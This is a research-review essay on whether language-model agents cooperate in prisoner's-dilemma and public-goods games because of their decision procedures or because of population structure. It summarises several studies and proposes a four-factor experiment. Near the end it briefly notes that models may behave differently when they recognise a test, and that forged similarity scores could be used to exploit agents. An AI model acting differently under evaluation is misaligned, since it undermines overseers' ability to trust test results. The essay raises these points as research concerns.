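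Every network had the same model and mix of personalities, so this comparison held the decision procedure fixed. The network changed mutual cooperation by at most 11 percentage points. Qiu attributes the change to shortcuts that let defectors reach clusters of cooperators that a regular network would protect.

But the regular network had the least clustering of the four, and its agents were about as close together as those in the heavily rewired network (3.04 links apart on average, compared with 2.97). A ring in which each agent is linked to the nearest four would have a clustering of 0.5. Qiu's regular network therefore seems to have had many shortcuts too, and it differed from the others because every agent had exactly four neighbours. It also came out ahead with other random seeds, so the network probably did matter, but the reason is unclear.

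Qiu then changed the personalities of the five best-connected agents in the uneven network. Cooperation was 44% with the original mix of personalities, 67.5% when all five had a cooperative personality, and 28% when all five had a competitive one. Compared with the original mix, making the five cooperative raised cooperation by 24 percentage points, and making them competitive lowered it by 16. The paper describes cooperation as more than doubling, from 28% to 67%, but this compares the two opposite interventions with each other.

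The hub experiment changed the prompts but not the links between agents, and the prompts strongly affected how agents decided. When pairs of agents played without a network, "feeling" Myers–Briggs types cooperated 76% of the time and "thinking" types 22%. The network amplified the effect of changing a few agents' decision procedures. Hubs take part in many more games than other agents, so some of the change in overall cooperation came directly from their own behaviour.

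Information about neighbours' behaviour affected cooperation more than the shape of the network did. When Qiu stopped telling agents how their neighbours had behaved in the previous round, cooperation fell from about 45% to 25%. Removing an agent's memory of its own games with a partner made almost no difference. These agents seem to have followed the common behaviour among their neighbours more than they returned favours, much like the people in the human network experiments.

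Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used the grid and the uneven network from the large human experiment, each with just over 600 agents. In their main comparison, every agent ran the same version of Llama 4 with the same instructions, so the decision procedure was fixed. The prompts called the two choices "green" and "brown" to make the model less likely to recognise a prisoner's dilemma and rely on what it learned about the game in training.

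When the agents kept the same neighbours, they cooperated 29% of the time on the grid and 31% on the uneven network. When their neighbours changed every round, they cooperated 24% of the time on the grid and 36% on the uneven network. Keeping the same neighbours therefore raised cooperation by 5 points on the grid and lowered it by 5 points on the uneven network, so the average effect was about zero.

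The choice of model made a larger difference. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues first tried nine open-weight models on the grid, and cooperation varied widely even though the neighbours, payoffs and instructions were the same. They chose Llama 4 because it came closest to the human average. Versions of Llama 3.1 with altered alignment training also behaved differently from the originals.

This is good evidence that an agent's internal makeup can matter more than the network around it. But it doesn't show that decision theory is the cause, because models differ in size, training data and how well they follow instructions, as well as in how they reason about similar agents.

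Networks may have more influence when strategies spread. In evolutionary theory, networks help cooperation because successful strategies spread to neighbours, but neither Qiu's agents nor those on the human networks copied each other in this way. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents followed strategies written in English, French or Hindi. The strategies evolved over 100 generations while the underlying model stayed fixed. Cooperation survived on every network and in every language, but its stability depended heavily on the network.

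### Do similar models cooperate better?

Showing models a similarity score can change their choices, but similar models might also cooperate better without seeing one. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) measured similarity separately from the games by giving 23 open-weight models the same texts and comparing the resulting patterns of internal activity on a scale from 0 to 1. All 276 possible pairs, including pairs of copies, then played four games meant to test cooperation.

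More similar pairs did better in all four. The researchers estimated how much results would improve if similarity rose from 0 to 1:

- **Guessing a word** from a partner's one-word hint: 88% more correct guesses.
- **A public goods game** in which the pot grows by 30% and the two players split it: 35% more money each.
- **Dividing a dollar**, where both players get nothing if their demands add up to more than $1: 30% more money each.
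- **Guessing two-thirds of the average guess**: a 4.5% higher score.

Real pairs ranged only from 0.11 to 0.92, so the differences between them were smaller than this.

The design comes close to testing the same agents with different partners. Every model played every other, and the analysis separated a model's general tendencies from the effect of how similar its partner was. Decision procedures varied between models, but each model stayed the same across partners.

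The evidence is less relevant to the prisoner's dilemma. Only the public goods game has the same conflict between individual and group interests, since a player gets back just 65 cents of each dollar they contribute. In the word game, both players want the same thing, and similar models may simply understand each other's hints.

Similarity might also reflect something else the paired models have in common. Potter and colleagues controlled for whether the models were copies, came from the same family, divided text into the same units and were close in size. Similarity was still the strongest predictor of cooperation, but going from the least to the most similar pair raised the standardised results by only 0.06 standard deviations.

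The link with cooperation was strongest for the models' early layers, which suggests that a shared understanding of words and meanings partly explains it. Players also saw each other's reasoning after each round of the public goods game, so models that understood each other better could have coordinated more easily. This explanation does not require a model to treat its own choice as evidence about its partner's.

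Models from the same maker aren't necessarily similar. In these measurements, the least similar pair was two sizes of Google's Gemma 3. Similarity also has a drawback, because similar pairs produced less varied work when they brainstormed stories and haikus together.

### Larger groups and changing populations

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three inexpensive models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to describe a strategy and then write it as a program. Half the prompts were for a strategy that served the group and half for a selfish one. This produced 9,216 strategies for three games, each lasting 20 rounds.

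The researchers then simulated 512 users, each of whom chose a model and one of the two attitudes. Users met in random groups and tended to copy the choices of users who earned more. The table shows total payoffs after 2,000 generations, where 0% is the lowest total possible and 100% the highest:

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a public good | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster, which takes contributions from half the group | 57% | 23% |
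| Harvesting a shared resource that can run out | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, at least four-fifths of users ended up with selfish strategies in every game. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some consist entirely of cooperative strategies by chance. If half of all users are cooperative, this happens in about 6% of groups of four but essentially never in groups of 64. Such groups earn a lot, so other users copy their strategies.

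The available strategies were the same for both group sizes, so the decision procedures were fixed in that sense, but the incentives differed. The public goods game doubled all contributions regardless of group size, so a contributor got back half of its contribution in a group of four but only a thirty-second in a group of 64. The collapse in larger groups is therefore partly an effect of payoffs.

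The instructions also had a large effect. When Willis and colleagues tested the public goods strategies against every possible history of a short game, Claude's group-minded strategies cooperated 68% of the time and its selfish ones 8%. For Gemini, the figures were 39% and 14%. There is also no single ranking of the models. In the shared-resource game, Gemini did well in groups of four whatever the mix of attitudes, but in groups of 64 it reached only half the possible payoff even when every strategy was group-minded. Claude and GPT did well in large groups where every strategy was group-minded.

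Other work kept the arrangement the same and changed the model. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied populations in which every agent ran the same model and could give up resources to benefit others. In each generation, the half of the agents with the most resources survived and advised the newcomers who replaced the rest. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase among those built on Gemini 1.5.

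Selection may not have caused these opposite trends. Models write new strategies each generation, and if a model tends to make them slightly more cooperative each time, cooperation would rise even if payoffs had no effect. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) makes this point and adds a condition without selection to its own experiment. Either way, the results differ by model even though the population structure is the same, which is evidence against the strong population hypothesis.

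Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) changed the model and the starting population. Four newer models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using three styles of prompt. Populations of 12 agents then evolved until one attitude took over. Some populations began with four agents of each attitude, and others with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents. In half the conditions, each move had a 10% chance of being flipped by mistake.

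On average across all the models and prompts, with and without mistakes, aggressive strategies took over in 21% of the balanced populations and 53% of those with an aggressive majority. Nearly all of this difference comes from the head start that aggressive strategies had in the second group. If payoffs had made no difference, the figures would have been 33% and 67%, so selection lowered both by about 13 points.

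The model's influence was smaller than the raw effect of the starting population. On average, aggressive strategies took over in 30% of runs with GPT-5.4 Mini and 43% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that outcomes depend more on which company made a model than on how new it is. But the style of prompt mattered about as much as the choice of model. Aggressive strategies took over in an average of 27% of runs when the prompt asked directly for a strategy, and the average rose to 42% when the prompt disguised the game as a real-world situation.

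### Changing the rules

The CoopEval benchmark gives a more direct comparison because the models, games and goals stayed the same while the rules changed. Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told every model to maximise its own points. The table shows average payoffs over four social dilemmas, scaled so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates:

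| Rules | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with a record of their recent games | 0.32 | not tested |
| New partners, with a record that also covers their past partners | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. A good mediator for the standard game would cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegated, and defect on behalf of a player who delegated alone. A player who delegates then earns 2 if the partner also delegates and 1 if the partner defects, while a player who defects earns 1 either way. A CDT agent loses nothing by delegating and may gain, so it has a reason to delegate even if it is not similar to its partner.

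In theory, all these rules allow rational players to cooperate, although Tewolde and colleagues' proof for the shorter records covers a weaker kind of equilibrium. In repeated games, for example, the chance of another round was 80%, well above the 50% needed for cooperation in the standard game. The large differences in practice must therefore come from how the agents responded to the rules. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that some rules are easier for models to understand and use. A contract states directly how the payoffs change, while models have to interpret a record of past games.

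Models defected 80–100% of the time against partners whose records showed a defection in their last game. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Cooperation was therefore much lower with new partners than with a fixed one. The rules also differed, so this gap can't be attributed to matching alone.

Selection shows the population's effect more clearly, because the table's two columns use the same models under the same rules and differ only in each model's share of the population. Changing those shares raised payoffs by 0.40 under repetition but lowered them by 0.05 in the one-shot game. Without any special rules, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated. Under repetition, contracts and mediation, it favoured models that could establish and sustain cooperation. Changing the mix of models can therefore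 have a large effect on cooperation, but the rules determine whether cooperation rises or falls.

These results also support the idea that rules can matter more than reasoning about similarity. The models most often justified their choices by citing their own payoffs and what would be stable in equilibrium, so they still had a selfish goal but found that cooperation now served it. Models still differed under the same rules, however. With mediators, GPT-4o averaged only 0.24 in the mixed population, while Claude and both versions of Gemini earned more than 0.85.

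Tewolde warns that the experiment compared particular versions of each rule, and that other versions might rank differently. For instance, a reputation system with an agreed standard for judging past behaviour might do much better. Rules may also have limits. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* proves that when contracts can't distinguish every relevant future situation, no common set of rules can remove all the loss of welfare. It proposes changing the agents too, so that they care about others' welfare as well as their own.

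### Agents that hardly respond to the stakes

Some cooperation doesn't seem to depend on incentives. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in groups of six. Each player started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed less than 120 in total, everyone lost their remaining units with probability *p*.

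An equal share of the target is 20 units. If everyone pays it, each player keeps 20 for certain, and if nobody pays, each keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average. Identical EDT agents that cared only about expected payoffs would therefore pay nothing when *p* was below 1/2 and 20 each when it was above. CDT agents could also pay 20 each when *p* was above 1/2, because the group would miss the target if any one of them withheld its share.

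In groups of copies, each model except Grok contributed about the same amount at every positive level of risk. Four of the five models also contributed when the risk was zero, while GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing. Similarity can't explain contributions at zero risk, because an agent loses money by paying even if all its copies pay too. Concern for the others can't explain them either, because the money helps nobody.

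Part of the reason is the prompt, which used the word "must" about reaching the group's target but didn't specify what players were trying to achieve. When Huynh and colleagues removed the moral language and told players that only their own payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini contributed almost nothing at zero risk. They still contributed about 20 units at just 10% risk, which could be a sign of extreme caution. GPT-5.6 Luna now contributed more when the risk was higher, about 8 units at 10% and 20 at 90%.

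All the models except Grok 4.20 responded much more to their partners than to the risk. When Huynh and colleagues put one model among five programmed players who always contributed the same amount, the partners' behaviour explained 69–92% of the variation in what these models contributed. The risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5%, but it would have explained half for a player that always chose the best response. These models' cooperation is therefore a counterexample to the idea that agents cooperate because they reason correctly about the game, but it is consistent with the idea that partners matter.

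Changing a group's composition could also change whether it succeeded. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but replacing one agent with Qwen cut the success rate to 11 games in 30. The models and prompts stayed the same. Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round, and because the Gemini agents contributed exactly their share, the group had no surplus to cover the shortfall. Groups of Claude agents usually contributed slightly more than necessary, so they could cover it.

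Huynh and colleagues then used these payoffs to simulate selection between models. In a population of six, all in one group, selection favoured Qwen because it contributed less than the other models and so earned more. At 90% risk, the resulting groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the model had been picked at random. In a population of 30, where agents met in random groups of six, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. The switch from Qwen to Gemini required a population of only seven or eight. Huynh and colleagues also cite an experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues in which prompts evolved towards defection when selection acted on individuals, but stayed cooperative when it acted on groups.

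A larger population helped in the study by Huynh and colleagues. They kept groups at six, so an agent that made its group fail could earn less than agents in other groups. Larger groups did badly in the experiments by Willis and colleagues, where increasing group size gave each agent less influence on whether its own group did well.

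## Why is it hard to separate the two in a simulation, and what design would do it?

In a simulation, an experimenter can vary how agents decide and whom they meet, then count how often they cooperate. It is hard to tell from this which factor matters more, because the result depends on which agents and populations the experimenter includes, and because changing one factor often changes the other.

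### A two-by-two experiment

Suppose an experimenter sends CDT and EDT agents into two markets where agents play the standard game. Half of the agents already in each market cooperate. Assortment, *r*, is 0.2 in one market and 0.8 in the other. The new agents' choices are correlated with their partners' to the same degree, and they know this.

When *r* is 0.8, an agent's partner matches its choice 90% of the time, so an EDT agent expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting. When *r* is 0.2, the partner matches only 60% of the time and the two values are reversed. A CDT agent defects in both markets. The rates of cooperation are:

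| | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT agents** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **EDT agents** | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| **Average** | 0% | 50% | 25% |

Replacing CDT agents with EDT agents raises cooperation by 50 percentage points on average, and so does moving agents from the first market to the second.

A statistician might use analysis of variance, which divides the variation in results among the factors the experimenter changed. If the effects of procedure and structure added up, EDT agents in the second market would cooperate 75% of the time. That is the sum of the overall average of 25%, 25 points for using EDT and 25 points for being in that market. They actually always cooperate, and the other three results also differ from the additive prediction by 25 points. These differences are the interaction, the effect that depends on the combination of procedure and structure. Here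 procedure, structure and interaction each account for a third of the variation.

Those shares change if the experimenter chooses a different sample, although each agent follows the same rule as before:

| What the experimenter samples | Procedure | Structure | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of each kind of agent and market | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| The same markets, but 90% of agents use EDT | 9% | 82% | 9% |
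| Equal numbers of agents, but 90% of markets have *r* = 0.8 | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| Markets with *r* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.9 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Only EDT agents, in the original markets | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When *r* is between 0.6 and 0.9, EDT agents always cooperate and CDT agents never do, so only the decision procedure matters. If every agent uses EDT, only population structure can matter. An experimenter who tested markets with *r* at 0.1 and 0.4 would see no cooperation, and so would have no variation to attribute to either factor.

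Changing one thing at a time is risky too. Kundu and colleagues did this with payoffs, wording and reasoning effort, because testing every combination would have taken too many experiments. In the two-by-two experiment, starting with CDT agents at *r* = 0.2, changing only the decision theory or only *r* has no effect, but changing both raises cooperation from 0% to 100%.

### Dividing variation and dividing causes

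Geneticists have long had a similar dispute about genes and environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), Lewontin argued that dividing the variation in a trait between genes and environment doesn't measure how much each one caused. If two men both lay bricks, we can compare their contributions to a wall by counting the bricks each laid. But if one lays the bricks and the other mixes the mortar, it would be absurd to compare the volume of bricks with the volume of mortar.

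Lewontin thought researchers should instead look for the norm of reaction, which gives the result for every combination of genes and environment. The two-by-two table is a small example. Unlike the shares of variation, it doesn't depend on which agents are common.

A factor can also explain all the current variation without being the only one that could change the outcome. Lewontin points out that a trait can be entirely heritable in one population and still respond to a simple change in the environment, which is why inherited metabolic diseases can be treated. Likewise, decision procedure explains all the variation in cooperation in markets where *r* is 0.6 or 0.9, but an operator could end cooperation there by lowering *r* to 0.3.

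Removing a source of variation can even increase the total variance. In the original experiment, a quarter of the agents cooperate, so the variance in cooperation is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. If every market had the same *r* of 0.8, half of the agents would cooperate and the variance would rise to 0.25.

If the effects did add up, so that switching to EDT raised cooperation by the same amount in every population, its average effect wouldn't depend on which populations the experimenter had sampled. But finding no interaction within a narrow range isn't enough to show this, because there is none between 0.6 and 0.9 but a large one between 0.2 and 0.8.

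Choosing the sample carefully may not fully solve the problem. *Diversity and its causes*, a later review of Lewontin's work, considers a uniform distribution, one chosen to suit the researcher's interests, and one that reflects how the population actually came about. For AI agents, the best choice is probably the range found in the market the designer cares about, but the result may then apply only to that market.

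### What a designer can learn from the shares

*Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (Northcott, 2008) describes a farmer who can improve either fertiliser or plant breed. Fertiliser accounts for 97% of the variation in plant height that the two explain. But if the farmer can afford either slightly better fertiliser, which adds 3 units of height, or the best breed for every plant, which adds 5, the breed is the better purchase. With a different pair of offers, fertiliser adds 7.5 and breed only 2.5. Northcott therefore measures a cause's strength by comparing the result with and without a specific change, holding everything else fixed.

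A designer of AI agents can do the same. If *r* is 0.4 and 80% of agents use EDT, nobody cooperates. Raising *r* to 0.6 would increase cooperation to 80%, provided the agents knew about the change, while converting the remaining CDT agents to EDT would have no effect. If *r* is 0.6 and 20% of agents use EDT, converting the rest would increase cooperation from 20% to 100%, but raising *r* further wouldn't change it.

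The shares of variation are still useful for describing a market as it stands. If structure accounts for 82%, knowing which market an agent is in predicts its behaviour much better than knowing its procedure. An operator could use this to decide which interactions to monitor. Lewontin also accepted that geneticists could use variances to predict how fast selection will change a population, although they need a finer breakdown of the variance.

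Experiments on language models already report how much of the variation in cooperation different factors explain. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation differed 48-fold between models. Which company made a model explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation. All of these are properties of the models, so comparing them doesn't show how much partners matter. Models from different companies also differ in their training data and in how they were trained to behave, as well as in decision procedure.

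Effect sizes can also mislead, because some of them aren't shares of a single total. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) examines how three kinds of cue affect whether models expect their partner to cooperate. For reasoning models, strategy scored 86%, reputation 30% and emotion 10%. These add up to more than 100% because the measure (partial eta squared) compares each factor only with the variation left unexplained. In the two-by-two experiment, where nothing is left unexplained, procedure, structure and interaction would each score 100%.

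### What else changes in a simulation?

Giving agents the same decision procedure also makes them more alike. Suppose ten models are equally common in a large market and meet at random, so each meets a copy of itself 10% of the time. If every user switches to the only EDT model, it will meet only copies of itself. Cooperation might then rise because of how that model reasons, because partners are now alike, or because of the two combined. To find out, an experimenter could run one market of identical CDT agents and another of EDT agents whose choices aren't linked.

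The same problem arises when the experimenter tries to vary likeness. Potter and colleagues could compare similar and dissimilar pairs only by giving a model a different partner, and a different partner may also be better at the game or write clearer hints. They adjusted for these differences statistically, which is less reliable than changing only likeness.

Selection causes a different problem, because population structure then affects which decision procedure agents use. In Alger and Weibull's model, selection favours agents whose degree of morality equals *r*, so after many generations, populations with different values of *r* contain different kinds of agent. Learning can have the same effect. In experiments by Weis and colleagues, the mix of training partners changed the policies that agents learned.

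An experimenter can separate these effects by moving agents to a different population after selection or training has ended. Agents that evolved at *r* = 0.8 would go to a population where *r* is 0.2, and vice versa. If the first group keeps cooperating, selection has produced a fixed habit. If it starts to defect, selection has produced agents that respond to their surroundings. Botanists do something similar when they grow plants from one habitat in another. Lewontin cites classic experiments on plants from different habitats, in which the effects of genes and environment were often not additive.

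Agents may also sort themselves into different environments. Lewontin gives the example of a heat-sensitive animal that seeks out cooler places, so that genes and environment no longer vary independently. The same problem arises when agents choose their partners or when a marketplace sends different models to different customers.

Signals of a partner's type give agents another ability, which is to recognize that type. Topper had no controls for this, so the FDT agents may have succeeded through recognition alone.

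Experimenters often try to change a language model's decision procedure through the prompt. But a prompt that names evidential decision theory may also lead the model to imitate texts in which that theory's followers cooperate, without calculating anything. Za and colleagues found that models told to be "rational" may cooperate more or less depending on who made them.

Prompts that describe a character are no more reliable. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) asked models to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found biases when they prompted for particular dispositions. The format of the prompt also affected whether aggressive or cooperative strategies did better. In *More at Stake* (2026), five models played with a selfish or a cooperative persona. When none of the payoffs shown was above 1, all five cooperated more when given the selfish persona. With larger payoffs, Claude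 and Gemini cooperated more when given the cooperative one. Multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change what CDT or EDT recommends, so these personas can't simply have switched the models from one consistent procedure to another.

Finally, an agent can be wrong about how similar it is to its partners. When Kundu and colleagues asked models to rate how similar another model was to themselves, the ratings depended more on which model was judging than on which model it judged or which questions it saw. The ratings may therefore reflect a model's general tendency to see others as similar. Some models also responded to scores they knew were random. When an experimenter changes an agent's partners and lets it infer how similar they are to it, as Meulemans and colleagues did, both the agent's beliefs and its true similarity change.

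### A four-factor design

To separate the hypotheses, an experimenter would need to vary four things independently:

| Factor | Two settings | How to control it |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | CDT or EDT | A program applies the chosen formula to the agent's beliefs |
| True correlation | 0.2 or 0.8 | Link that share of games, so that both players must choose alike |
| Believed correlation | 0.2 or 0.8 | Tell the agent a figure, then ask what it believes |
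| Matching | Whole population or neighbourhood | Change where partners come from, with the share of linked games fixed |

In a linked game, the partner would be a copy with the same instructions, beliefs and random numbers, so it would make the same choice. In the other games, the computer would draw the partner's move from a stored pool of moves, half of them cooperative. Neither player would affect the other in either kind of game, so CDT agents would have no causal reason to cooperate. Language models may give different answers to identical inputs, so an experimenter using them would have to measure how often linked copies made the same choice.

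The simulation needs a separate setting for matching because agents that meet their neighbours may also compete with them, as the results on networks showed. In the neighbourhood version, linked copies would come from nearby and compete for the same places once selection began. Agents wouldn't see earlier rounds, so they couldn't retaliate.

There are 16 combinations. In a single round, theory predicts that agents will cooperate in only four, where they use EDT and believe the correlation is 0.8. True correlation and matching shouldn't affect this choice, but true correlation determines whether it pays:

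| | True correlation 0.2 | True correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **EDT agent that believes 0.2** | defects, earns 1.8 | defects, earns 1.2 |
| **EDT agent that believes 0.8** | cooperates, earns 1.2 | cooperates, earns 1.8 |

CDT agents always defect, so they earn the amounts in the top row.

The experimenter would then repeat the experiment in two versions. In the first, agents revise their beliefs based on their results. In the second, beliefs stay fixed and agents that earn more become more common. If true correlation affects cooperation only in the first version, it works by informing agents. If it also affects cooperation in the second, it works by changing which agents survive.

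To set beliefs independently of the truth, the experimenter must misinform some agents. Kundu and colleagues warn that models may become familiar with published experiments of this kind, which would make later tests less valid. The experimenter should therefore check what each agent believes, for example by asking how likely its partner is to cooperate if the agent cooperates, and how likely if the agent defects. The difference between the two answers is the correlation the agent believes in.

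This check can distinguish an agent that doesn't believe in the correlation from one that believes in it but ignores it, as a CDT agent would. Models' choices can differ from what their beliefs would suggest. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, non-reasoning models' decisions followed their expectations about their partner, but reasoning models gave more weight to strategy and less to emotion when they decided than their expectations would suggest. Because the questions might prompt a model to think about correlation, half of the agents should answer them only after choosing.

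### Controls and other games

The experiment also needs scripted agents that can't reason. Agents that always cooperate or always defect would show how much structure and selection alone can change cooperation. Agents that cooperate with any partner carrying their own label would show how much cooperation recognition can produce. Mimics that carry the label but defect would test whether that cooperation survives exploitation.

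A scripted agent could behave like an EDT agent in the standard game by cooperating whenever the stated correlation is above 1/2. Testing both agents in games with different thresholds would show the difference. When mutual cooperation pays 5 and a lone defector gets 6, an agent that reasons from similarity should start cooperating at 0.2. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price, and the one with the lower price takes customers from the other. According to Kundu and colleagues, full cooperation is the only outcome in this game that fits their similarity theory when similarity is above 2/3, compared with 1/2 in the standard game.

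A stag hunt would distinguish CDT agents from agents that always defect, though many simulations treat the two as the same. In this game, cooperating is the better choice if the partner cooperates and the worse choice if it doesn't. A CDT agent should therefore cooperate if most of the stored moves are cooperative, while a hardwired defector never will.

Caring about similar partners is harder to rule out, because it can produce the same choices as evidential reasoning. It would help to use a one-sided game in which an agent can give up 1 so that a similar partner gains 2, and the partner has no choice to make. A selfish EDT agent keeps the money, because giving it away would not be evidence of any benefit to itself. An agent that cares enough about its partner gives the money away.

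The experiment would be a manageable size. With nine models, five games and 100 samples for each of the 16 combinations, the first stage would take 72,000 decisions. Tewolde reports more than 50,000 for the CoopEval benchmark, and Za and colleagues analysed far more. A hundred samples would give a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect the large effects that theory predicts. The experimenter could then test more values of the correlation around the point where each model switches.

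### What result would favour each hypothesis?

The experimenter should choose the range of correlations before seeing the results and publish the cooperation rate for every combination as well as the averages. Under this design, the hypotheses make different predictions.

The weak decision hypothesis would be supported if changing agents' decision procedure affected cooperation more than changing true correlation or matching did, across the range found in the market of interest. For example, switching from CDT to EDT might raise cooperation by 60 points in most populations, while moving the same agents between populations changed it by 10. To credit evidential reasoning in particular, the experimenter would also need to show that agents that only recognise their own label can't reproduce the pattern across the different games.

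The opposite result would support the weak population hypothesis. After learning or selection, cooperation would rise steeply with true correlation for agents of every kind, including the scripted ones, and changing the procedure would make little difference. If matching also affected cooperation with the correlation held fixed, that would further support the hypothesis, because it would show that who competes with whom matters too.

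If only EDT agents in highly correlated populations cooperated, neither factor would matter more in general. The useful result would then be the value of *r* at which cooperation begins.

Cooperation might also depend on what agents believe about the correlation, regardless of the true correlation. This would favour the decision hypothesis in a single round, since how agents use their beliefs would determine what they do. Anyone who could forge a similarity score could then exploit them. Kundu and colleagues describe this as a problem of trustworthiness, because a score that gives no evidence about the partner may be only a persuasive label.

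### Measuring agents directly

Some researchers doubt that more experiments of this kind are worth running. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes measuring the properties of individual agents instead. It gives four reasons why cooperation in a simulated dilemma is weak evidence about real situations:

- Simple games don't resemble real settings, and in complex ones it is hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability.
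- Models respond to irrelevant details of wording, and have probably met the famous games in training.
- A model that isn't good at pursuing goals may cooperate by mistake, which could be falsely reassuring.
- Models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

The alternative is to study how a property affects the outcome when agents interact, and separately measure how far a given agent has that property. The Cooperative AI Foundation cites the dataset of Newcomb-like questions as an example of such measurement. Decision theory is one of 27 properties on the foundation's list. Others that matter here are altruism, whether an agent favours some partners over others, and what it assumes about agents it knows nothing about. Researchers could test each property with many different tasks, so that one odd prompt or familiar game would affect the results less.

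The concern about competence has weakened, at least for simple games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports that models come close to the theoretical benchmarks in competitive games such as sealed-bid auctions. The same models differ enormously in how much they cooperate, and inability to play simple games probably isn't the main reason. The four-factor design doesn't remove the concern about artificial settings. Even between games, cooperation in one may be a poor guide to behavior in another. In the same experiments, models that cooperated often in the prisoner's dilemma were no less demanding when they bargained.

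However, measuring properties can't entirely replace simulations, because researchers have to let agents interact to learn how a property affects outcomes. Even if a perfect test showed that an agent uses EDT, we couldn't predict whether it would cooperate without knowing what it believed about its partners. In the two-by-two experiment, the same EDT agent cooperates in one market and defects in the other.

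Tewolde offers another reason to keep running simulations. A marketplace operator may have no control over the agents that use it, but can choose the rules. The CoopEval results showed that theory alone can't identify which rules will work best. When models had to judge new partners by their records, uncertainty about others' intentions appeared in their written reasoning far more often than under any other rule. Testing each model alone probably wouldn't have revealed this.

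Predictions from measured behaviour are useful but incomplete. At best, Za and colleagues' predictions explained 70% of the variation in how a model acted in new scenarios.

The Cooperative AI Foundation accepts that its list of properties may omit or misdescribe important ones, and says simulations can test whether agents with known properties behave as predicted. Researchers could do this with the four-factor design by first measuring each model's decision procedure, concern for others and assumptions about strangers, then publishing a prediction for each of the 16 combinations before running any games. If a model that tested as selfish and evidential defected against a partner it believed to be 80% correlated with itself, either the test measured something that doesn't carry over to behaviour, or another property affected the choice.
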